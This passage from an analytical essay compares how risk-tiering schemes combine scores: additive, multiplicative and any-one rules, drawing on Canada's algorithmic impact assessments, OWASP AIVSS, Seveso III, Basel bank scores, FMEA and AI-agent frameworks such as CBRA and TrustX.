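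Missing information lowers the total too, because the instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know. An expert may catch the mistake later, since the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells reviewers to check the answers and confirm the level first. However, departments need a peer review only from Level II upwards, so a project that wrong answers put in Level I doesn't get the check most likely to find them.

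### What the published assessments look like

Departments must publish their assessment results. Only five assessments had appeared when *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* (Bitar, Hall and Deshaies) examined the policy. Kaye counted 22 by August 2024, nearly half of them from the immigration department. One of that department's assessments (IRCC, 2023) shows 52 risk points and 35 mitigation points, which put the system at Level II with no reduction for mitigation.

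Two assessments of very similar systems show how much a system's level depends on the maximum possible score. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that sorted a backlog of old insurance claims gives it 27 points and Level II. The department used a newer version of the questionnaire for a second model, which does the same kind of sorting for the same programme. That model scored 30 points but received the lower Level I, which exempted it from peer review.

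This is almost certainly because the maximum had gone up. If the boundaries were the same, 27 points can exceed 25% only when the maximum is below 108, and 30 points can stay within 25% only when it is about 120 or more. A version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* with 51 risk questions had a maximum of 126, compared with 169 today. Every new scored question raises the maximum, so a system that scores nothing on the new questions gets a lower percentage even though the system hasn't changed.

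The questionnaire grew because officials wanted it to cover more kinds of harm. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed new questions about, for example, what happens to people a system wrongly includes or overlooks. Each addition is sensible by itself, but it makes every existing answer count for less unless someone adjusts the boundaries or the weights.

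The two forms also differ on whether the project is in an area of intense public scrutiny, which changes the score by three points. Two people who make slightly different judgements on a dozen questions could easily end up on different sides of a boundary.

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the assessment of a system that sorts applications for Canadian visitor visas. The system was rated Level II, with "little to no impact" on applicants' rights and freedoms. The immigration department justified that answer partly by noting that the system can approve an applicant's eligibility but can't refuse anyone. The paper compares the assessment with Reddit posts by applicants, who described how long waits and refusals affected job offers and family plans. One pregnant applicant wanted her parents there for the birth.

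Reddit users aren't a representative sample, and many of their complaints concern the visa process as a whole rather than the software. But even if the department had accepted that the effects on applicants were serious, the score might not have risen much, because 52 points are spread across 20 impact questions and changing one answer usually adds little. Adding the scores keeps the level stable but also makes it insensitive to the answer that may matter most.

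### Ten factors in a security score

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has a scoring system for AI agents called AIVSS. Version 0.8 came out in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS scores individual security flaws, but OWASP also suggests that a company's risk committee use the scores, together with its own judgement, to classify each agent as high, moderate or low risk. The class determines how much review the agent gets before release.

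The calculation begins with the flaw's score on CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10 for the severity of software vulnerabilities. The assessor then rates the agent on ten factors, including autonomy, tool access, memory and the ability to modify itself. Each factor gets 0 if it is absent, 0.5 if it is partial and 1 if it is fully present. If B is the base score and F is the sum of the ten factors, then

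uplift = (10 − B) × (F / 10) × T

final score = (B + uplift) × M.

T is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if nobody has. M is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

For example, a flaw might have a base score of 6.0 in an agent whose factors add up to 7. The base score is 4 points below the top of the scale, so the uplift is 4 × 0.7 × 0.97 = 2.716, where 0.97 is the multiplier for an attack that someone has demonstrated. The sum is 8.716, and multiplying by 0.83 for partial safeguards gives 7.2. The bands start at 4.0 for medium, 7.0 for high and 9.0 for critical, so the flaw moves from medium to high because it is in an agent.

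AIVSS therefore multiplies the main terms but adds the ten factors. The case for the uplift is that agents make ordinary flaws worse. OWASP's example is a database flaw in an agent that can read the data, understand it and email it to a competitor. This harm requires several things at once, including tools and the freedom to use them, but a sum counts each factor separately.

Adding scores can give very different agents the same total. In one of OWASP's own worked examples, an attacker slowly changes the goals of an online assistant that has no relevant tools and only partial autonomy. In another, a compromised software library gives an attacker control of an agent with full autonomy and broad access to its host system. Both agents have a factor sum of 6.5. If both had the same flaw, with a base score of 6.0, each would get an uplift of about 2.5 and a final score of 8.5 before any safeguards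 are counted.

OWASP also lists the factors that matter most for each type of risk. For tool misuse, these are autonomy, tools and the use of natural language to control the agent. For cases where nobody can trace what an agent did, they include poor visibility and changing identities. But the formula gives all ten factors the same weight for every type of risk, so the list can guide an assessor but doesn't change how the score is calculated.

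The multiplier for safeguards has a large effect because it applies to the whole score. The score can't exceed 10 before that step, so it can reach at most 8.3 with partial safeguards and 6.7 with strong ones. Strong safeguards therefore keep even the most severe flaw below the high band, and partial ones keep it below the critical band. OWASP calls the 0.67 multiplier for strong safeguards provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their safeguards work. It also tells assessors to assume safeguards are weak unless they can show otherwise, which treats missing information more cautiously than Canada does.

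### How much worse is a 4 than a 3?

OWASP warns that its final scores "are not interval data", so the step from 5 to 6 need not mean the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. It tells users not to average scores across several flaws, and to treat a 9.4 and a 9.7 as equally urgent because both are critical. Adding up the ten factors earlier in the calculation has the same problem, because it assumes that the step from absent to partial is as large as the step from partial to full, and that it is equally large for all ten.

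If a partially present factor counts as 0.5 and a fully present one as 1, an agent with all ten factors partially present scores 5, while one with four factors fully present and six absent scores 4. If a partial factor counted as 0.3 instead, the scores would be 3 and 4, and the order would reverse. Nothing in the rating sheet justifies choosing 0.5 over 0.3.

Among the five test systems, relabelling the top level from 4 to 10 was enough to move the office assistant from second place by sum to last. The table shows how the order changes along the way, with the top level worth L points and the other levels left alone:

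| System | Sum | L = 4 | L = 7 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab model | L + 3 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| Mass chatbot | L + 4 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Plant agent | L + 6 | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| Office assistant | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Public agent | 4L | 16 | 28 | 40 |

The plant agent scores higher than the office assistant once L is above 6, the mass chatbot once it is above 8, and the lab model once it is above 9. Someone who thinks a system able to operate a chemical plant is far more dangerous than one that can edit office files might well set L to 10, and an ordinal scale provides no basis for calling that choice wrong.

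If one system scores at least as high as another on every dimension, and higher on one, its sum is higher for any choice of points, provided that all the weights are positive. The public agent therefore always comes first. Any other order depends on how many points someone has put between the levels.

### Adding amounts of the same kind

Adding is much safer when the quantities have a common unit. The EU's Seveso III Directive, a law on preventing major industrial accidents, puts sites that store dangerous chemicals into a lower or an upper tier. Each chemical has a threshold for each tier, in tonnes. A site could hold many chemicals and stay just below every threshold, so the directive includes a summation rule. The operator divides the amount of each chemical by its threshold and adds the fractions:

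q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + …

If the total is 1 or more, the site is in that tier. For example, the upper-tier threshold is 25 tonnes for chlorine and 200 tonnes for ammonia. A site with 15 tonnes of chlorine and 100 tonnes of ammonia is below both, but its total is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so it belongs in the upper tier.

These fractions are proportions of a dangerous amount, with a true zero and equal steps. Compensation also makes sense here, because less chlorine can make up for more ammonia when the danger is a cloud of toxic gas. The directive allows compensation only within each broad type of hazard. Operators calculate separate totals for health hazards, physical hazards such as fire and explosion, and environmental hazards, and the requirements apply if any one total is 1 or more. A site therefore can't offset a large stock of explosives by having few poisons.

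The US Department of Energy uses a similar method for its nuclear facilities. It sets a threshold for each radioactive material in each hazard category. Operators divide the amount of each material present by its threshold and add up the results. Half the threshold of one material and half the threshold of another together count as a full threshold. The thresholds already account for how harmful each material is, so a gram of plutonium counts for more than a gram of a much less harmful material.

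For AI systems, this supports adding within a dimension. If a developer offers the same model through a chatbot, a search engine and an office program, breadth should be measured by the number of distinct users across all three. Otherwise the developer could stay below a threshold by dividing one service into several. But a regulator can't add ten million users to a permission to transfer funds in the same way, unless someone first estimates how much harm each factor leads to.

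### The score for the largest banks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, adds different dimensions together into a score that avoids some of these problems. The score identifies banks whose failure could damage the world's financial system. Banks with higher scores have to hold more capital (money from shareholders that can absorb losses).

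The score has five categories, each with a weight of 20%: size, connections with other financial institutions, complexity, cross-border activity, and how hard it would be to replace the bank's services. The indicators are mostly amounts of money. For each one, the Committee divides the bank's amount by the total for a large international sample of banks and expresses the result in hundredths of a per cent. A bank with 3% of the sample's total for size gets 300 points in that category.

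The final score is the weighted average. A bank enters the lowest group at 130 points and moves up a group with every further 100 points. Banks in the lowest group must hold extra capital equal to 1% of their risk-weighted assets, and this rises to 1.5%, 2%, 2.5% and 3.5% in the higher groups. The Committee created the top group partly to discourage banks from growing into it.

The category for services that are hard to replace, such as processing payments, has a cap of 500 points. Suppose a bank scores 300, 300, 300 and 200 in the other categories and 1,000 in this one. The cap lowers its average from 420 to 320, which reduces its extra capital requirement from 2% to 1.5%. The Committee introduced the cap because a few banks that dominate these services would otherwise have scored higher than it intended. Some AI schemes instead let one very high score override the rest.

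Shares of a world total are better suited to adding than levels from 1 to 4, because the steps between shares are equal within each indicator. Weighting the indicators equally is still a policy choice. The method counts a 3% share of payments the same as a 3% share of lending between banks, although the two aren't equally dangerous. The score is also relative, so a bank that hasn't changed looks safer if all the other banks double in size.

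Errors in the bank score are less serious than errors in many tiering schemes because the capital requirement changes in small steps. A bank that is placed in the wrong group by a few points, perhaps because it reduced its business before the reporting date, usually holds half a percentage point too much or too little capital. At the boundary between Canada's Levels II and III, by contrast, a difference of a few points determines whether a person has to make the decision.

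### The case for simple sums

The best evidence for adding scores comes from psychology. Robyn Dawes's 1979 paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* compared expert judgement with simple weighted sums. Dawes called a model "improper" if its weights were not the statistically best ones. The weights could be equal, or even random as long as each had the right sign.

In one comparison, people tried to predict the grades of graduate students from ten pieces of information about each student. The correlation between their predictions and the real grades was 0.33, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. An equally weighted sum of the same ten pieces reached 0.60. Dawes argued that people are good at choosing which facts matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them. A sum uses the same weights every time, while a person may weigh a fact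 heavily in one case and overlook it in another.

This is a reason for caution about replacing a crude formula with a committee's overall impression. Dawes's conditions also seem to fit AI systems fairly well. A simple sum does best when increasing any one quantity pushes the outcome in the same direction whatever the other quantities are, and more autonomy or wider tool access rarely makes a system safer. On this view, the dimensions do interact, but a sum will still get most of the ranking right.

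The usual reply is that these results rest on frequent, observable outcomes. Students get grades every year, so researchers could check whether the sum worked. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes to test a score against. Dawes has a partial answer, which is that equal weights can be set without outcome data, so they are attractive when such data are scarce. But someone still has to choose the right dimensions and set the levels sensibly, and without outcome data they can't check whether they did.

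Correlation also measures how well a formula does across all cases, so a formula can do well while misjudging a few unusual ones. That is acceptable for student admissions, where one wrong decision does about as much harm as another. But with AI systems, most of the expected harm may come from a few unusual cases, such as an agent with modest capabilities that controls a chemical plant.

Adding scores is therefore easier to justify for common, moderate harms than for rare, extreme ones. A company with thousands of agents could record how often each one deletes the wrong file or sends a message to the wrong person, and check whether agents with higher totals make more of these mistakes. If they don't, the company can change the weights. Attacks on water supplies are too rare for it to test the weights this way.

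## Multiplying scores

A product is the right rule when harm requires every factor and each factor is a true quantity or a conditional probability. Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices. It makes 100,000 payments a year and gets one in 10,000 wrong. Staff fail to notice 20% of the wrong payments, and each of those costs €500 on average. The expected loss is

100,000 × 0.0001 × 0.2 × €500 = €1,000 a year.

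The loss is zero if any factor is zero, as with an AND gate, and halving any factor halves the loss. Because the result is in euros, the company can start its top tier at, say, €10,000 a year and explain what that boundary means. The choice of units doesn't affect the ranking, since counting the payments in thousands would divide every system's result by the same number.

Most multiplicative schemes keep this structure but replace the quantities with scores from 1 to 3 or 1 to 10. The result then has no unit, and the ranking can depend on how someone numbered the levels.

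### Multiplying quantities is adding logarithms

The logarithm of a number, in base 10, is the power of 10 that equals it, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

log(a × b × c) = log a + log b + log c.

Ranking systems by the product of several quantities gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the quantities' logarithms, because a larger number always has a larger logarithm.

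Many risk scales are already roughly logarithmic, so multiplying their scores can rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose a breadth score of 1 means ten users, 2 means a hundred, and so on up to 6 for a million, while a harm score of 1 means €10 of damage per user, 2 means €100 and 3 means €1,000. A system that scores 6 for breadth and 1 for harm causes €10 million of damage in total, while one that scores 3 for both causes €1 million. Adding the scores gives 7 and 6, which ranks the systems correctly, with the one-point difference representing a factor of ten. Multiplying them gives 6 and 9, which reverses the order.

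Adding scores that stand for orders of magnitude already multiplies the underlying quantities, so multiplying the scores is a mistake. A formula with plus signs may therefore add risks or multiply them, depending on what the levels mean. One level must also stand for the same factor on every scale, or the scores need weights to correct for the difference. If one level of breadth means ten times as many users but one level of harm means only twice the damage, the harm score needs a weight of about 0.3, the base-10 logarithm of 2.

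If two systems have the same score on one dimension, that score doesn't affect which system ranks higher when scores are multiplied, as long as it is above zero. The same is true when scores are added. The unsupervised agent (2,4,1,t) and the supervised assistant (2,1,4,t) tied when their scores were added, and they tie again here, with a product of 8t.

### The risk priority number

Engineers have multiplied risk scores for decades in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team lists the ways a product or process could go wrong and decides which to deal with first. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, traces the method to a 1949 US military standard and says Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s. The team scores each failure from 1 to 10 on severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection (how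 hard it is to catch in time). Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number, which runs from 1 to 1,000.

A defect hurts a customer only if it occurs, gets past inspection and has a harmful effect, so multiplying the damage, the frequency and the chance of escape would give the expected harm. But the scores are only ranks. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) examines analyses of two antibiotics by teams at two English hospitals. An occurrence score of 5 meant once every six months, 8 about once a month, and 9 once every three or four days. Going from 5 to 8 therefore makes a failure six times as frequent. Going from 8 to 9 makes it about nine times as frequent but raises the risk priority number, the product of the three scores, by only an eighth.

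Shebl and colleagues also report several earlier criticisms by Bowles. The thousand possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different numbers. No multiple of 11 can occur, and the highest value after 1,000 is 900. These gaps look odd but do little harm if the team only wants to know which failures exceed a threshold.

A worse problem is that very different failures can get the same score. The values 60, 72 and 120 can each come from 24 combinations of severity, occurrence and detection ranks. Quality Digest's *AIAG/VDA's FMEA Manual Major Advance* (2020) compares two failures that both score 240. The first has severity 10, occurrence 8 and detection 3. Inspectors catch nearly all of these defects, but one that escapes can kill the customer. The second has severity 3, occurrence 8 and detection 10. Most of these defects reach customers, who suffer a minor annoyance. The two failures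 could in principle have the same expected harm, but their equal scores are no reason to think they do.

The effect of a one-point change also varies. Severity, occurrence and detection scores of (3,8,8) and (8,3,8) both give a product of 192. If severity is one point higher, the first product rises to 256 and the second to 216.

One response is to add the three scores instead of multiplying them. *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, 2019) describes this method, which is in the 2018 edition of IEC 60812, the international standard for this kind of analysis. It is meant for cases where the team can measure all three scores on logarithmic scales. The sum has no gaps, and a one-point change in any score always has the same effect. But the sum has even more ties than the product, because there are only 28 possible totals and as many as 75 combinations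 can share one. These ties matter much less if the scales are truly logarithmic with equal steps, because combinations with the same total then represent about the same expected harm.

Ciani and colleagues also compared other formulas, including exponential ones that produce far more distinct values. They found that each fixed some of the drawbacks but introduced others, and concluded that the classic product is still suitable in many real cases.

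### A table replaces the product

The car industry replaced multiplication with lookup tables. Suppliers to both North American and German carmakers had been using two different handbooks, one from the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) and one from the German industry association VDA. In June 2019 the two organisations published a joint handbook, which replaced the risk priority number with a set of "Action Priority" tables (AIAG, 2019).

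The tables give each combination of severity, occurrence and detection a high, medium or low priority. Severity has the most influence and detection the least. For a high priority, the team must either improve the design or process or justify in writing why the existing measures are enough. The team should do one of these for a medium priority, but need not do either for a low one. In Barsalou's example, scores of (10,6,2) and (2,6,10) both multiply to 120, but the first gets a high priority and the second a low one.

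The table keeps a useful feature of multiplying, which is that a low occurrence score can offset high severity. A failure with severity 8 and occurrence 1 has a low priority whatever its detection score, which is reasonable if it practically never happens. But good detection can't make a potentially fatal failure with an occurrence of 6 a low priority.

Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of scores to find out whether the change would create more work. A team that acted on every high and medium priority had about as many failures to deal with as one that acted on every risk priority number of 100 or more, and a team that acted only on high priorities had fewer. Real failures are not spread over the scales like simulated ones, so a particular factory could get a different result. SAE, an engineering standards body, allowed either method in its 2021 standard.

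Neither method helps if the team overlooks a failure. Shebl and colleagues compared the hospital teams' work with 22 reported incidents involving the two antibiotics. Nine were of kinds the teams hadn't listed, and seven of those were missed doses.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's four factors

AI schemes have taken up multiplication as well. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) is a method for companies that want to sort AI products and suppliers into low, medium and high risk. Its formula is

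system risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact radius.

The Alliance describes roughly what each score should mean:

| Factor | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Convenience features, nonessential analysis | Affects customers or routine decisions, with workable fallbacks | Revenue, safety, security or legal duties depend on it |
| Autonomy | Recommends, and people review | Takes limited actions under approvals or set limits | Chains tools, launches jobs or other agents, adapts its behaviour |
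| Permission | Narrow, read-only access to non-sensitive data | Targeted changes, or reading sensitive data in well-separated systems | Changes live systems or policies, impersonates users, handles encryption keys |
| Impact radius | Isolation and easy rollback limit any one event | No separate description | Damage spreads widely and is hard to reverse |

The text describes a five-point scale, but the scoring table has only three points, low (1), medium (2) and high (3). This lowers the maximum score from 625 to 81.

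In the first of two worked examples, a tool that suggests marketing content scores 1 on everything, for a total of 1. In the second, an agent that can change access rules for a company's live systems scores 3, 2, 3 and 3, with a stated total of 48. The same figure appears in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), but 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 is 54. No four whole-number scores from 1 to 3 multiply to 48, and changing one of the listed scores to a whole number outside that range wouldn't give 48 either.

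More seriously, the method has no numerical cut-offs between its tiers. It describes them by their consequences. Errors in a low-risk system are trivial or easy to reverse, while a failure in a high-risk system could kill people or do massive financial damage. Two companies could therefore agree on all four scores and still choose different tiers. If a company divided the range from 1 to 81 into three equal bands, the top band would start just above 54. The Alliance's high-risk example would then be medium-risk, and only a system that scored 3 on all four dimensions would be high-risk.

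The factors also overlap. The Alliance defines impact radius as the greatest plausible harm from one incident, given the autonomy and permissions the company has granted. Autonomy and permission therefore enter the product twice, once as separate factors and once through impact radius.

### Do small cuts sharply reduce the risk?

The Alliance argues that because the score is a product, small improvements to an agent's guardrails or permissions can "materially compress" the total risk. This is true of the score. In the example with a product of 54, lowering permission from 3 to 2 cuts the product by a third, to 36. If the narrower permission also lowers impact from 3 to 2, the product falls to 24. The sum of the same four scores would fall from 11 to 10, or to 9 with the lower impact.

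The risk may fall by more or less than the score, depending on what the company changed. If the agent can no longer alter access rules on live systems, it can't cause harm that way, and a fall of a third understates the improvement. If the company only makes the agent's credentials expire sooner, a bad change made in the first minute does as much damage as before. An assessor might lower the permission score by one level in either case. An improvement too small to change a level has no effect on the score.

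Under this formula, a one-point reduction also lowers the score most when it is made in the dimension that is already safest. Reducing autonomy from 2 to 1 would halve the example agent's score to 27, while reducing permission from 3 to 2 would cut it by only a third. A company seeking the lowest score for the least effort might therefore start with autonomy, even if the agent's wide permissions were the main danger.

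Still, the Alliance's point about incentives is reasonable. When harm does require all the factors, a strong control on any one of them greatly reduces the risk, and a product reflects this better than a sum. The Alliance also tells companies to keep the four separate scores, because two suppliers with the same combined score can have very different risks.

### The zero problem

The scale in the Alliance's table starts at 1. If it started at 0, a system with the lowest score on any one dimension would get a product of 0, however high its other scores were. The five test systems illustrate this if every score drops by one, so that the scale runs from 0 to 3 instead of 1 to 4.

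| System | Scores from 1 to 4 | Product | Scores from 0 to 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab model | (4,1,1,1) | 4 | (3,0,0,0) | 0 |
| Mass chatbot | (2,1,4,1) | 8 | (1,0,3,0) | 0 |
| Plant agent | (2,3,1,4) | 24 | (1,2,0,3) | 0 |
| Office assistant | (3,3,3,3) | 81 | (2,2,2,2) | 16 |
| Public agent | (4,4,4,4) | 256 | (3,3,3,3) | 81 |

The plant agent's product falls to 0 because its breadth is at the lowest level, even though it can open valves in a chemical plant without asking anyone. A sum would be 4 points lower for every system, so the order would not change.

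A score of zero is correct only when the quantity is actually zero and the harm can't happen without that quantity. An agent with no tools, for example, can't damage equipment through tool use. But the plant agent's breadth score of 0 means "a few engineers", and a chemical accident doesn't require many users.

Starting the scale at 1 prevents the zeros, but 1 is just as arbitrary a starting point. On a scale from 1 to 4, a system with scores (1,4,4,4) has a product of 64, and one with (3,3,3,3) has a product of 81. If the scale ran from 3 to 6, the same systems would score (3,6,6,6) and (5,5,5,5), with products of 648 and 625. Their order would reverse even though the assessments of both systems had not changed.

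### A product plus a capped tool score

Adding a separate term can stop one low factor from cancelling everything else. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a mixed formula for AI agents at financial institutions:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T.

I is impact, from 1 to 10. A is autonomy, from 1 if a person approves every action to 5 if nobody reviews individual actions. T is the sum of the weights of the agent's tools, up to a maximum of 20. A tool has a weight of 0.5 if it reads internal data, 1 if it reads external data, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes and 5 if it makes irreversible ones, such as wire transfers. The highest possible score is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38. Tier 1, the strictest, starts at 28.5 and Tier 2 at 15.2. Lower scores are in Tier 3.

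The cap prevents a long list of harmless tools from dominating the score. One of the paper's 17 invented agents is an indexer that searches company logs with 60 read-only tools. Its impact is 2 and its autonomy is 1, so their product is 2. Adding the uncapped tool score of 30 would give it 32 points. The mixed formula caps the tool score at 20 and gives it 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2, which is clearly Tier 3.

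But the cap also hides how dangerous the tools are. The log indexer has the highest tool score of all 17 agents, while the agent that executes trades gets 13.

In Narayanan and Nagaraj's scoring, tools add at most 8 points, which is less than the 15.2 needed for Tier 2, so they can't lift an agent that has almost no points from impact and autonomy. Narayanan and Nagaraj say they prove more than this, that a wide range of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier, but tools can easily lift an agent near a boundary. An agent with impact 7 and autonomy 3 gets 12.6 points from those two factors, and 14 read-only internal tools bring it to 15.4, in Tier 2. In the paper's own inventory, seven of the 17 agents are in a higher tier than they would be without the tool term.

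The formula can also put a dangerous combination in the lowest tier. Take an agent with an impact of 2, full autonomy and the maximum tool score:

0.6 × (2 × 5) + 0.4 × 20 = 6 + 8 = 14.

This score is below 15.2, so the agent is in Tier 3. Four irreversible tools are enough for a tool score of 20, so this could be an agent that sends wire transfers with nobody reviewing them. In Tier 3, it would need only a check on the overall pattern of its outputs before release. Tier 1 would also require testing whether malicious instructions can hijack the agent and testing its tools with extreme values.

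An agent with such tools arguably should never have an impact score of 2, since the paper's description of impact reserves a 10 for agents that can write directly to a trading or credit system without human confirmation. But if the impact score has to account for the tools, the tier depends almost entirely on one judgement, which the business unit that owns the agent makes and a senior risk officer countersigns. If they underestimate the impact, a correct list of tools can't make up for it. If the impact score already reflects tools and human approval, the formula counts both twice, as the Alliance's does.

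### What the Human Development Index gives up for a year of life

Every product has trade-offs built into it, and they can be surprising even when the inputs are real measurements. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) uses the Human Development Index to rank countries by life expectancy, education and income. It converts each into an index from 0 to 1. Until 2010 it averaged the three, so a high income could make up for poor health at a constant rate. It then switched to the geometric mean, the cube root of the product, which UNDP's *Technical Notes* (2025) still use:

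HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3).

With this formula, a 1% fall in any of the three indices has the same effect on the overall score. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated that in Zimbabwe, then the poorest country in the data, any gain above $0.51 in annual income per person would have raised the score even if life expectancy fell by a year. In the richest countries, the gain had to exceed about $9,000.

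The low value comes from Zimbabwe's position near the bottom of the income scale. If a country's income index is 0.01, raising it to 0.02 doubles the product, which offsets a fall in the health index from 0.40 to 0.20. If its income index is 0.80, the same rise of 0.01 offsets only a fall in the health index from 0.40 to about 0.395. The zero problem also arises at the bottom of each scale. Our World in Data's *Human Development Index* gives the current minimums as 20 years of life expectancy and $100 of income per person, and a country at either minimum would have an overall index of 0 whatever its other scores.

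Francisco Rodríguez defended the new HDI formula in NYU DRI's *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010). He argued that the index measures people's capabilities, not their welfare, so its trade-offs don't put a price on life. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that Rodríguez had himself criticised the old index for its constant trade-offs, and that anyone who cares how far one component can substitute for another cares about trade-offs. Ravallion seems right, because an index that ranks countries has to treat some losses as worth some gains, whether it is said to measure capabilities or welfare.

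Ravallion preferred Chakravarty's formula, which also avoids constant trade-offs. But Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, found that although Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs, the Human Development Index produces more sensible rankings. Both the trade-offs and the rankings are therefore worth checking before adopting a formula. In the Alliance's score, lowering autonomy from 3 to 2 exactly offsets raising criticality from 2 to 3. A hospital could move an AI system from booking appointments to setting drug doses, add some approvals, and end up with the same score.

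High scores are good in the Human Development Index, so multiplying them means that one very bad result pulls down a country's total. In a risk score, high numbers are bad, so multiplying lets one very safe dimension pull down the total even when another is very risky. The lab model (4,1,1,1) therefore has a product of 4, while a system with (2,2,2,2) has a product of 16.

A designer can reverse this by scoring safety instead, as 5 minus the risk score. The lab model then has safety scores of (1,4,4,4) and the other system has (3,3,3,3). Their products are 64 and 81, so the lab model now ranks as less safe. If safety is defined as 4 minus the risk score, the most dangerous level gets a safety score of 0, and any system at that level on one dimension has a total safety score of 0.

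## Rules under which any one dimension is enough

Under the any-one rule, a single score at its threshold puts a system into the tier, however low its other scores are. Multiplying the lab model's scores gives only 4 out of 256 because three of its dimensions score low, but under the any-one rule its capability score of 4 is enough to put it in the tier.

A system stays out of the tier only if all four scores are below their thresholds. An assessor can therefore stop after finding one score that meets its threshold, but has to check every dimension to clear a system. This helps when information is missing. For example, if an agent's ability to transfer money is enough to meet one threshold, the regulator doesn't need to find out how many people use it.

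The rule is justified only if each dimension, at its threshold, is dangerous enough to warrant the tier even when the others are at their lowest level. How dangerous it must be depends on the cost of the tier. Suppose top-tier oversight costs €1 million a year and would prevent an accident that costs €500 million. The oversight is worth its cost if the chance of the accident is above 0.2% a year. A dimension can therefore meet the condition even if it rarely leads to harm alone, provided the harm is very large. It fails the condition if the harm is modest, or if it can't cause harm without the others.

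### Does the premise hold for the test systems?

With a threshold of 4 on every dimension, the lab model, the mass chatbot and the plant agent are all in the top tier, each for a different reason.

The lab model (4,1,1,1) is in a high tier only because of its capability. It has few users and no tools, so it can do little harm in its current setup. But autonomy, breadth and tool access depend on how a model is set up, and the developer or someone who stole the model could change all three in a day. Low scores on those dimensions are weak reassurance about a very capable model, so the premise that one high score is enough is fairly convincing here.

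This kind of rule is less convincing for the mass chatbot (2,1,4,1), which qualifies through breadth. In its study of reach, the Joint Research Centre did not expect wide use alone to cause a catastrophe, and the covert chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested barely changed people's opinions. A regulator could still want to watch such a system, but probably not as closely as one that might help build a weapon.

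The any-one rule correctly puts the plant agent (2,3,1,4) in the top tier, but it wrongly puts the voice remote there too, because both score 4 for tools. The plant agent is dangerous because it can open valves without anyone's approval. A person confirms each of the voice remote's commands, which makes it much safer.

The three systems also need different kinds of oversight. The most important safeguard is protection against theft for the lab model, bias testing for the chatbot, and limits on the valves for the plant agent. If everyone in the top tier has the same duties, each company will do some work that is barely relevant to its system.

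### Twelve critical dimensions

The TrustX framework for company agents, which Liu and colleagues published in July 2026, applies the rule to twelve dimensions, each scored from 1 to 3. A score of 3 on any dimension puts an agent in the top tier, and the average score never affects the tier. They call this a "critical dimension" approach and argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one.

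They scored seven typical agents to show how it works:

| Type of agent | Dimensions scored 3 | Average | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 4 | 2.33 | Top |
| Tool-using agent | 2 | 2.08 | Top |
| Vehicle, robot or industrial machine | 4 | 1.92 | Top |
| Decision support | 1 | 1.42 | Top |
| Purchasing and payments | 0 | 1.25 | Middle |
| Knowledge assistant | 0 | 1.17 | Middle |
| Code autocomplete | 0 | 1.17 | Middle |

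The decision-support system only advises people. Its one score of 3 is for data sensitivity, because such systems may use medical or financial records. Its average alone would put it in the lowest tier, and Liu and colleagues present it as an example of a risk that averaging would hide. That seems reasonable for a hospital, where a leak of patient records is serious whatever else the software does. But the hospital can then move the system out of the top tier only by giving it less sensitive data, however much it restricts the system in other ways. The autonomous agent has four scores of 3, and its owner would have to lower all of them to change its tier.

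None of the seven agents is in the lowest tier, which requires a 1 on all twelve dimensions. Liu and colleagues expected code autocomplete to qualify, since it only makes suggestions that a programmer can ignore. It scored 2 for remembering the session and 2 for seeing confidential code, and either score alone was enough to put it in a higher tier. Most useful office software also remembers something or reads an internal document, so it would probably miss the lowest tier too.

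The payments agent may be in the wrong tier. It scores 1 for action authority, which the framework's rubric reserves for read-only or advisory systems. Full authority to execute transactions scores 3. If the agent makes payments by itself, its average should rise only from 1.25 to 1.42, but its tier should change from middle to top. Because one high score is enough to set the tier under an any-one rule, an error in a single score can put a system in the wrong tier.

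Liu and colleagues consider the objection that their framework is too restrictive. They mention ambient voice technology, which hospitals in Britain's National Health Service introduced despite its high-risk features, and which has made clinical work more efficient. They answer that an early warning gives developers time to build safeguards, and that products built without regard to governance won't survive once the rules become binding. The voice technology also shows that a high-risk label need not stop a useful product. But a warning helps only if it distinguishes some agents from others, and with twelve ways to trigger it, most agents may get one.

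### Tier inflation

Suppose each of n dimensions has a probability p of scoring high, and the dimensions are independent. An agent avoids the top tier only if it avoids a high score n times in a row, so the share of agents in the top tier is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

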